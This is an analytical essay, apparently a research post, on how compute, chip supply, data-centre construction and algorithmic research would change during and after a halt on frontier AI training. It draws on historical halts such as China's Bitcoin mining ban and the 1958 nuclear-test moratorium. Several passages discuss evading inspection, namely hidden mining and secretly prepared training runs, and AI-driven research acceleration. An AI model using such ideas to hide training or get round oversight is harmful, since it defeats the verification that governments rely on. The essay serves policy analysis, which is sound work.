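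A large enough fall in prices could lead owners to delay construction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models an American data centre that draws 100 megawatts and is worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late costs its owner about $543 million. At current prices it earns nearly $200 million a month, or up to $2.4 billion a year, so a year's delay costs about as much as opening on time and earning 23% less in the first year. The owner should carry on if prices fell by 18%, but would do better to wait if they fell by a third. This is a rough test, but a 23% fall isn't large and would only undo the rise in GPU prices that Epoch AI reported in May.

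Owners of half-finished sites would be more likely to carry on because they have already spent part of the money. They could also finish the building and delay the chips, which cost the most and usually arrive last. Investors would probably treat the year-long halt as a delay if they trusted the end date.

The world might then have close to three times as much AI compute on the day of restart as when the halt began, most of it running inference. The largest sites could have grown at least as much. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, compute in the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 per year.

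Companies also have a backlog of chips to install. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12–16 million were running. If purchases slowed during a halt, builders could install the backlog, and running capacity would grow faster than purchases for a while.

### A long halt with no end date

A long halt would probably look similar in its first year, because companies would still have contracts to honour and half-built sites to finish. After that, they would have to justify new chips by inference alone, and they would already have plenty of spare compute that had been used for training. If Anthropic used all its compute to serve users, it would have about three times as much for them as it does now. Its spending on serving users grew about 2.7-fold in the past year, so the freed compute would cover about 13 months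 of growth at that rate.

Demand for inference might eventually replace the lost demand for training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million AI agents at once on frontier models. To use that capacity, customers would need a great deal of work that existing models could do well enough. Competition would also tend to push prices down, since no developer could pull ahead with a better model.

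The next table shows how the stock of AI compute would change at different levels of spending, starting from 1. It assumes that the stock triples in the first year in every case, and that each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate. It ignores chips wearing out.

| Spending after the first year | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
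| Enough to keep tripling the stock | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Flat | 3 | 5.6 | 19 |
| Down by half | 3 | 4.3 | 11 |
| Down by 90% | 3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The top row is unrealistic even without a halt. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers use most of the world's AI compute, continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require capital spending to more than double annually, which would be possible only if AI sped up the whole economy. Much less hardware would therefore accumulate during a long halt than a steady growth rate implies, though the stock would still grow nearly fivefold if spending fell by 90%. Heninger's point would lower these numbers further, because chip makers with falling sales would have less money to design better chips.

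A halt would reduce construction before it reduced inference. Builders could cancel planned sites and some already under construction. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites this as proof that plans can change after building begins. Lenders would probably refuse to finance a site built mainly for training. When training resumed, developers would have a large but ageing stock of chips, few new sites, and suppliers that had scaled down to match demand for inference. If rumours of a restart spread a year or two earlier, orders could recover before the halt ended.

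### A halt that also limits chip production

If governments also limited chip production, the price of renting compute would probably eventually rise. The ban on training would free some compute at first, but customers would still want more inference every year, and the number of chips would barely grow. Owners of existing chips would earn more, and investors would prefer them to chip makers, which would lose most of their sales. A limit announced in advance could also cause a rush of orders before it took effect.

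Some construction might continue, since an owner could put up a building, connect the power and wait for chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that delays could leave chips in warehouses without power. A limit on chip production could do the opposite and leave powered buildings without chips. Whether owners would pay for empty buildings would depend on how soon they expected the limit to end.

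On the day of restart, developers would have few more chips than when the halt began, and all of them would be in use serving customers who pay well. Chip makers couldn't return to full output immediately. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and holds a model's weights. Its makers might have switched their production lines to ordinary memory during the halt, and new chip and memory factories usually take years to build. Developers could still move their existing chips back to training.

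### Moving chips from inference to training

A company that controls its own chips could switch them back to training quickly. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it wouldn't need to move the chips physically. The switch mostly involves software and scheduling, and probably takes days or weeks. The network is a bigger constraint, because pretraining needs one large cluster, whereas a company can serve customers from many scattered sites. A company that had built mainly for inference might have plenty of compute but no single site suited to a very large run. It could still use the scattered chips for the inference part of an RL run.

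A developer would need longer to get back chips it has rented out. Epoch AI reports that xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Those chips become free 90 days after either company gives notice to end the contract. Other rentals run for years. A developer that rented out most of its chips during a halt might start its first large training run months after its rivals.

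The main cost to a company of moving chips away from customers is lost revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion on $2.4 billion of serving compute, or about $6.80 for every dollar of compute. It could lose up to that much revenue for each dollar of compute it moved. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company would cut its least profitable uses first, and prices might have fallen by then. Free users would probably notice first, through lower limits or slower answers, followed by customers without guaranteed service.

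A developer might not need to take much computing power back from customers to restart final training runs. If these runs use a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, they account for about 7% of its total compute over a year, roughly the share that serves free users. A three-month run would need up to four times that share during those months. Resuming all research would be harder. If every chip had gone to customers during the halt, Anthropic would have to take back two thirds of them to restore its earlier split between research and customers.

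Moving compute back to research would be much easier if OpenAI's total compute were growing. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would double in six months. OpenAI could give every new chip to research and return to an even split between research and customers by then, without taking anything from customers. If few new chips were arriving, OpenAI would have to take chips for training from paying customers, which would help slow a rebound after a production limit.

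### How quickly could companies add new sites?

Finke reports from Epoch AI's data that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site should take 12 months. A gigawatt site is ten times the size of the data centre that Phillips-Robins and colleagues model. The 12-month figure is consistent with Epoch AI's other publications. Its newsletter puts build times for gigawatt sites at two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025), and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range in Epoch AI's database from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

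A four-month build looks exceptional, and few companies could count on repeating it. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to date the start of construction, then looks for signs that a site has power and cooling. Where it has no better evidence, it assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is on, which is already longer than four months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an average American project takes about 24 months from approval to its first running chips.

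Power and construction often delay new data centres even when companies have plenty of money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Once a building is ready, installing the chips is much faster. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

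A developer's first runs after a halt would therefore have to use sites that were already built or nearly finished. A company that wanted a new gigawatt site ready on the day the halt ended would need to start construction one to two years earlier, which would give inspectors an early sign of its plans. After a one-year halt, most available sites would be ones that companies had started building before the halt. A three-year halt would leave time to plan and build new ones, if anyone was willing to pay for them.

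## What would happen to AI research during and after a halt?

If researchers keep working during a halt, training efficiency might go on growing by a factor of 3 or 3.5 a year, as it did before. But those rates come from years when the largest runs were also growing. A halt would limit researchers to small runs, and they can't discover or test every method on a small model.

### What researchers can find with small experiments

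In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each one's original paper. Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could have developed about half of them. Even the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips.

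A quarter of the improvements needed almost no operations, often because they only do the same mathematics faster. Some of these still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a way to train large models across many chips, required hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s. A limit on cluster size would have stopped that work, although a limit on operations wouldn't have.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But he counted only published successes, so his compute totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to check that a method still helps in a large model. The compute used to develop new methods also grew about 2.5 times a year, and on that trend the median method would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Researchers short of compute would presumably use less, though, by running smaller experiments and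 abandoning weak ideas sooner.

### Methods that show their value only at scale

Some methods save the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. Others save more as the model grows. Suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove falls as a/C^α with an old method and b/C^β with a new one, where C is training compute. If the new method needs only C/f operations to match the old one at C, setting the two errors equal gives

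f = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If α is three quarters of β, for illustration, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving 5.6 times larger. A small trial of such a method would miss most of its benefit, and might even show a loss.

The Transformer seems to be a method of this kind. The LSTM, an older design, reads text one fragment at a time, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once and so make better use of many chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both designs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Removing four later improvements from the Transformer made it less efficient but hardly changed how it scaled.

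They then extended these results to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the other improvements they counted for only 2.6. The remaining factor of 3.7 comes from a 2022 correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests that this correction came late because the mistake mattered little until runs were very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. Under a strict cap, researchers could easily overlook a similar mistake.

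Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, criticises the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Ho also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data seems to explain this improvement more easily than scale.

A smaller experiment had similar results to Gundlach and colleagues' work. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of nanoGPT, a simple open language model. Methods they expected to help at any scale together cut the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. Both models were tiny, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size in frontier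 models.

Better data may be easier to develop during a halt. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. When the two were measured together, efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.57 a year. Patel and Han caution that good filtering might matter less for large models, which also have room to learn from poor data.

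Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent model that matches its performance and cost $73 to train. He attributes about a sixfold reduction in cost to cheaper hardware. That leaves a 100-fold reduction from software over seven years, or roughly a factor of 1.9 per year, although his breakdown is partly guesswork.

Small-scale research might therefore multiply efficiency by about 1.5 to 2 a year instead of 3. If the largest cluster grew 2.5 times during a one-year halt, the first run afterwards would have about 4–5 times the effective compute of the last run before it, instead of 7.5 times. But these experiments leave out RL, which has produced much of the recent progress.

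### Could someone find a far more efficient method?

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer, the core learning methods behind language models have improved by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace language models and to need very little compute to reach human-level ability. If he is right, researchers could develop it on modest hardware even while a halt kept every large data centre under inspection. They could also test ideas much faster than today, because each experiment would be small.

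The Transformer supports only part of this argument. Researchers invented it on one machine, but turning it into today's models took much larger runs. Ho doubts that very large gains at a fixed amount of compute are easy to find, since otherwise researchers would probably have found them already. But a halt might change where they look. Barnett suggests that strong caps could push them towards methods that need less compute, and a longer halt would give them more time to search. Byrnes's prediction is hard to test in advance, and he says he has no experience training language models.

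### Improving existing models

Developers can also make models more capable without pretraining a new base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months improved its models only through RL and other training after pretraining. If this outside analysis is right, a ban on large pretraining runs could still allow much progress. A ban on all new training would stop this work. Under a cap on operations, whether the work could continue would depend on how much RL a developer wanted to do and whether the base model's compute counted towards the limit.

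A model already trained to reason can reason for longer without further training. The developer lets it produce more intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more inference compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the improvement from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to a tenfold gain in training efficiency. Much of that improvement came from the reinforcement learning used to train the models to reason, so developers couldn't repeat it just by letting an existing model reason for longer. But long reasoning would become cheaper if inference prices fell during the halt.

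Better software around a model can also help by letting it run programs, look up files and check its own work. Suppose a model solves half its tasks in one attempt, and a reliable checker recognises correct answers. If attempts were independent, two would solve 75% of the tasks and four about 94%. In practice, extra attempts would help less, because a model often fails again for the same reason.

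Developers could also use a large existing model to train small ones that fit under a cap, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Ho notes that distillation doesn't by itself take developers beyond the abilities of the model they copy. During a halt, it would mostly let capped models catch up with the old frontier.

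When training resumed, developers could use much of this work in their next model, along with any training data they had stockpiled.

### When AI systems do the research

A halt that allows inference would let AI systems do research unless its terms forbade that. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, whereas running it takes only a few. He warns that a model able to automate AI research could advance algorithms quickly through inference alone.

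AI's ability to do AI research still looked incomplete in mid-2026. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reported that frontier companies were working to automate their engineers and researchers, but that humans remained important. He expected the balance to shift substantially toward automation within several years. He also wrote that there is no public answer to how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. Without one, it's hard to estimate how much AI-written code speeds up development overall.

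During a halt, AI researchers would probably do best on problems they could test with small runs. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested data work as a good candidate, since an AI could try many datasets and see which produces the best model. Methods that need large runs would be harder, because thousands of AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of experiments.

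The main worry is that better AIs would speed up research, which would produce still better AIs. Ho describes the usual test, which is that progress should accelerate if doubling all the research effort so far would more than double training efficiency. Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. Ho thinks they exaggerate the value of research effort because they ignore gains that came from bigger runs. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software in one year at about 15%. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the limited supply of training data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

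A halt on training would interrupt this cycle, since AI systems doing research could find better methods but couldn't use them to train large successors until training restarted. If they had spent the halt working on algorithms and data, the first new model could combine a year or more of their results and then join the research. The second and third models could therefore arrive unusually quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists a ban on this kind of rapid acceleration among Plan A's principles.

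### The first year of research after a restart

A store of untested ideas would raise output in the first year after a halt. Many of the ideas would fail, because methods that work in small models often don't work in large ones. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who found this in practice. The gains from the successful ideas would also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the total gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. A company with many promising results would therefore gain less than it might expect from them.

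Testing the ideas would also take time. Suppose a company thinks of ten methods a month that need a large test, and before the halt it has enough compute to test ten a month. After a one-year halt, it has a queue of 120. If its compute has quadrupled, it can test 40 a month and clear the queue in four months while keeping up with new ideas. If its compute has only doubled, clearing the queue takes a year. If its compute hasn't grown, the queue never shrinks, and the company has to guess which ideas are worth testing. Larger models would need more compute for each test, so clearing the queue would take longer than these estimates.

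Publication rules could increase or reduce research output. Plan A's requirement to publish algorithms would let everyone restart with the best known methods and avoid repeating one another's experiments. Without such a rule, a company might keep its findings secret to gain an advantage at the restart. Scher suggests that inspectors could review permitted but sensitive research before publication. That would probably slow the spread of useful results, including some safety work. Researchers might also take a while to return to their old habits after the halt.

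Staff losses would lower research output. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, and that the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare. If governments made such research illegal, he expects total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. At 5%, a two-year ban would produce only about five weeks' worth of ordinary research, leaving few new ideas to test when it ended. Companies would also have to rebuild teams whose members had found other jobs or moved to safety research, and those who stayed would be out of practice at large training runs. AI systems could fill some of the gap if they had become good enough at research by then.

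If a halt allowed research and chip growth, the first year after it would probably be very productive. After a long ban on research, progress in that first year could easily be slower than in the last year before the halt, despite the extra chips.

### Does a halt need to restrict research?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that hardware limits can't prevent every gain from better algorithms, so governments need some way to anticipate and perhaps guide research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, because algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. If someone could eventually train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, controlling large clusters would no longer help.

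The best reason not to restrict research is that a compute limit may slow the most important advances on its own. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on scaling could make it harder to discover new algorithms and to benefit from them. A research ban would also be difficult to define and enforce. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, although larger experiments would be easier to detect.

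Whether a halt needs research restrictions depends a lot on how long it lasts and how quickly small-scale research advances. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, and Scher and colleagues' cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP. Training an equally dangerous model under the cap would require methods 100 times more efficient. That would take about ten years if efficiency grew 1.57 times a year, and just over four years if it grew 3 times a year. It would take only two years at Ho's best guess of about 10 times a year, which includes gains from later training. Research restrictions would therefore add little to a one-year halt, unless AI systems were already doing most of the research. A halt meant to last decades would probably need either research restrictions or a cap that keeps falling.

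## What happened when halts in other fields ended?

Nobody can test these estimates on a real AI halt, but people have stopped other technologies and later started them again. If rebounds are common, some of those technologies should have caught up with their old trends.

### Heninger's search for a rebound

Heninger looked for such cases in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* and summarizes his answer as "No." He used the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a product's average cost and output over time, and AI Impacts' Discontinuous Progress Investigation, whose 21 case studies mostly cover record performance. He searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a flat stretch, then fast growth back to the trend. When he found that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the flat stretch and whether better inputs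 had driven the recovery.

The graph of optical cable capacity fits the shape best, but the delay came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable needed one big design change, but the fourth needed three that worked only together. Progress in particle accelerators also stalled when old designs reached their limits and sped up when new ones replaced them.

Among halts with an outside cause, the closest match is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the gap, but private buyers could get them fairly easily only after 1958. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years after the 1963 record but didn't quite reach the old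 trend before progress stopped again.

This is how a compute overhang forms, because an important input improved while the technology that needed it stood still. But few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suggests that someone might have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more. AI developers would have far more money, and many would be waiting to use better chips as soon as they could.

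Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved a lot during the ban, so brewers and distillers might have returned with much cheaper drinks. He couldn't find cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. The Great Depression could explain some of the drop in drinking.

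The search is decent evidence that rebounds rarely appear in long-run data. It is weaker evidence that halts rarely cause them, because most of these technologies probably never had a halt imposed from outside, and Heninger doesn't say how many did. If only five did, one partial rebound among them would be a rate of one in five. A short halt could also fail to show up on a graph with data points only every few years.

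### Bans that turn into rules

Heninger acknowledges that his explanations for the lack of rebounds are more speculative. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the end date approaches, and it only has to defend the existing law. The industry that opposes the ban has probably lost money and influence in the meantime. When a ban does end, regulators often keep part of it as permanent rules.

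His example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt because some experiments might create dangerous microbes. The request was voluntary and covered only certain kinds of experiments, though Heninger describes it as a ban on all recombinant-DNA experiments. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with guidelines that still ruled out some experiments and set precautions for others. Regulators later relaxed some of the guidelines, but Heninger notes that the field remains more tightly regulated than before 1974.

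This supports his claim that bans turn into rules, but the rules didn't hold the field back much. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists and their partners had gotten bacteria to make human insulin. It's hard to call this a rebound, because the field was too young to have an earlier growth trend to return to, and the halt lasted only about seven months. But it suggests that an AI halt could end in permanent safety rules and still be followed by very fast growth.

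The recombinant-DNA halt also depended on a small community of scientists who published their work and largely knew one another. AI researchers once had similar habits, but frontier companies now keep many of their methods secret and have much more money at stake.

Heninger's other explanation, besides weaker demand for inputs, is that money and people leave. Investors can return quickly after a ban, but skilled workers respond more slowly. Students choose other careers if they expect a ban to last more than a few years, and people already in the field may switch. This explanation best fits a young industry that depends on the promise of future revenue. AI companies with large inference revenues would be less likely to lose investors and staff, at least at first.

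He also points to nuclear power, where construction costs were falling in the 1960s before safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, but nobody expects the millionfold cut implied by extending the old trend to the present. The example is a fair reason to be wary of extending trends for decades, but it is weak evidence about a halt of a year or two, because concrete and steel never improved at anything like the rate of AI chips.

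Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. But his search covers technologies in general, and a few individual halts have more in common with AI.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next block of transactions to a public record and receives new coins. The hash rate is the total number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hash rate from the difficulty of the puzzle and how quickly new blocks appear.

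China had long hosted more bitcoin mining than any other country, but its share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). The Chinese government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and local authorities enforced it over the following months.

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's hash rate fell by 38% in June 2021. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures a fall of 51% from the peak in May to the low point around the start of July. On the lowest day, 27 June, the hash rate was 57.47 EH/s, about 70% below its level before the ban. Daily figures are noisy because blocks arrive partly by luck, so the two smaller estimates are probably more reliable.

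By 21 December the hash rate was back to 193.64 EH/s, almost its old level, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The recovery took about six months from the low point.

Financial incentives help explain the speed. The network pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines take part, so miners elsewhere earned more when the Chinese machines shut down. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that the hash rate should therefore recover eventually unless a ban permanently lowers the price of Bitcoin, though a shortage of new machines could delay the recovery. There was less of a shortage in 2021 because the Chinese machines still existed and their owners wanted to use them.

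Many of the machines moved abroad, some of them by truck from China into Kazakhstan, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Mining companies there received many calls from owners looking for space. Kazakhstan's share of the world's mining rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August, while the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%. These increases exaggerate the moves, because when the world total shrinks, a country's share grows even if its own mining stays the same. Kazakhstan's boom was short. Its power supply failed repeatedly that winter, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones.

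The next table gives approximate hash rates in EH/s. The world totals for 2021 and 2022 come from dividing the American hash rate by the American share, both from the Cambridge Centre. The 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which uses a different method.

| Date | World | United States | China, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 149 | 16 | Largest share |
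| August 2021 | 121 | 43 | About 0 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 71 | 40 |
| Mid-2026 | 940 | 345 | 115 |

The total hash rate grew by 55% in the five months from August 2021 to January 2022, which was unusually fast. From January 2022 to early 2026, it grew by an average of about 54% a year. Most of the fast growth after the ban probably came from owners switching idle machines back on, which they could only do once. If the hash rate had grown by 54% between January 2021 and January 2022, it would have reached about 230 EH/s instead of 188. By this rough measure, the network had made up its losses by January 2022 but was still almost a fifth below where it would have been without a ban.

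### Mining that continued in secret

The reported drop in Chinese Bitcoin mining to almost zero in July and August 2021 was misleading. In September, the same data showed 30.47 exahashes per second in China, or 22% of the world total. The data come from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their rewards. The pools infer a miner's location from its internet connection, and those that reported to Cambridge covered only about 37% of the network in mid-2021.

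The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks a good share of the miners had probably never stopped, and had hidden their location by connecting through other countries. In August, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have more than 9% of the world's mining, although neither has a known mining industry. Miners may have stopped hiding their location once they felt safer. They also used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

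In the reported figures, China accounts for about three fifths of the world's growth in mining between August 2021 and January 2022. If many of the machines in China had been running all along, other countries contributed more of the growth than those figures show. The recovery is still real, because the world total doesn't depend on where miners claim to be.

Secret mining in China has continued. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country at about 145 EH/s, or 14.1% of the global total, in the fourth quarter of 2025. In December, the authorities shut down sites in Xinjiang, in the far west, and China's hash rate fell by about 13%, according to Philpot's second-quarter update. By the third quarter of 2026 it was about 115 EH/s, and China was still the third-largest mining country five years after the ban. That hash rate is higher than that of China's legal miners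 in April 2021, but modern machines make many more guesses for the same electricity, so China probably has fewer machines now.

These figures deserve some caution. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, which sells services to miners. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted mix of pool data, trade in mining machines and use of mining software. A miner who hides from the pools might still appear in the trade data, but these indirect signs can't give an exact count.

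China's mining ban is the closest case to AI because it concerned large stocks of computing hardware that owners could move, hide and switch on quickly. But it resembles a unilateral AI halt much more than a coordinated one, because mining continued in other countries and owners could move their machines there. A ban in every country would have removed that option.

Bitcoin hardware also differs from AI chips. It can only mine, so an idle machine earns nothing and its owner has a strong reason to restart it, whereas AI chips could run inference during a halt on training. Ju and colleagues compare Bitcoin with Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose miners then used ordinary GPUs, and argue that GPU owners can more easily sell their chips, move them or find them other work. Ethereum's hash rate fell by only 26%, but mostly because little of its mining was in China. The study also measures how evenly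 mining was spread among participants, not how fast total computing power recovered, so it gives only indirect support to the idea that AI chips would restart faster.

Mining is also easier to hide than frontier AI training, because a miner can split its machines among many small buildings and lose almost nothing, whereas pretraining a frontier model requires thousands of closely linked chips. Persistent mining in China is therefore better evidence that people could hide small experiments or inference than that they could hide a frontier training run. However, the public hash rate shows how much mining is happening worldwide, even when nobody knows where, and there is no equivalent public figure for AI training.

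### The deepwater drilling moratorium

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The US government halted deepwater drilling in late May, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. It lifted the halt on 12 October.

Drilling didn't resume when the official halt ended. The regulator, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), now required companies to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed, and no company could do this until mid-February 2011. BOEMRE approved the first permit on 28 February (BOEMRE, 2011). In practice, the halt lasted about nine months, compared with about four and a half officially.

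Some of the first permits were for resuming wells that the moratorium had interrupted. Energy Voice's *SO WHO has applied to resume deepwater drilling* lists BHP Billiton and ExxonMobil among the companies that received these, and Chevron as the first to receive a permit for a completely new exploration well. The government approved the first new deepwater exploration plan, from Shell, on 21 March, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Approves First Gulf of Mexico Deepwater Exploration Plan* (2011).

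After the sixth permit, the regulator's director, Michael Bromwich, said that some people thought approvals were too fast and others thought they were too slow, and that his staff were working "as quickly as our resources allow" (BOEMRE). Approvals later sped up. BP, which had owned the well that blew out, received its first new permit in late 2011. By then the total was 165 permits for 46 wells, according to BSEE, which had taken over safety regulation. By September 2012, BSEE's *Status of Gulf of Mexico Well Permits* listed 566 permits for 154 wells.

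That works out at five or six wells a month until late 2011 and about ten a month afterwards. Wells are a better measure than permits because each well needed between three and four permits on average. The permit counts start only after the spill, so we can't tell from them whether approvals ever exceeded their old pace. The number of rigs working in the Gulf fell by more than half in 2010 and took roughly two years to recover. That looks more like a slow return than a rebound, and high oil prices would have encouraged drilling in 2011 and 2012 anyway.

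An AI halt that ended with new safety tests could follow the same course. Developers might have the chips and the permission in principle, then wait months for someone to design a test and for a small agency to process the applications. This would slow even developers with a large overhang. But an AI developer could prepare data and run small experiments during the wait, whereas a drilling company can't drill secretly while its application is pending, because a regulator can see a deepwater rig from the air.

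### The nuclear-test moratorium

By early November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. No inspectors verified the halt. In December 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, carried out its first test in February 1960.

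Weapons design continued during the halt. American laboratories ran several dozen experiments with almost no nuclear yield, and designers on both sides accumulated ideas that they could fully check only with a real explosion. The situation was quite close to an AI halt that caps large runs but allows small ones.

At a meeting in July 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev overruled him. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August and resumed testing on 1 September, less than eight weeks after the meeting. On 30 October it tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded.

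Standard counts give the following numbers of tests.

| Year | Soviet Union | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 16 | 32 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 | 2 | 1 |

Nuclear testing shows the clearest rebound among these cases. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, more than in any previous full year. It carried out 138 from 1959 to 1962, compared with 136 if it had continued at its 1958 pace, so it made up almost exactly for the tests it had missed. The United States carried out 106 over the same four years, well below the 308 it would have reached at its 1958 pace. But 1958 was an unusual year, because both countries had rushed to finish tests before the moratorium. At the 1957 pace, the Soviet Union would have carried out only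 64 tests in four years and the United States 128.

The countries also restarted at different speeds. The United States carried out a small underground test on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the first Soviet one, but did not begin its large series of atmospheric tests until late April 1962. It had to respond to a restart that the Soviet Union had scheduled and prepared for.

American sensors quickly detected the Soviet explosions from pressure waves in the air, shaking in the ground and radioactive debris. The preparations were much harder to detect. American officials had worried for some time that the Soviet Union might be preparing to test, but they seem to have had little firm warning before the announcement. In March 1962, President Kennedy cited the secret preparations and said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

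A secret AI training run would be harder to detect than these tests, because it causes no explosion. The preparations might be easier to see, since a developer without spare chips would need to buy them or build a data centre. But a developer that already had the chips could prepare its software and data as quietly as the Soviet scientists prepared their bombs.

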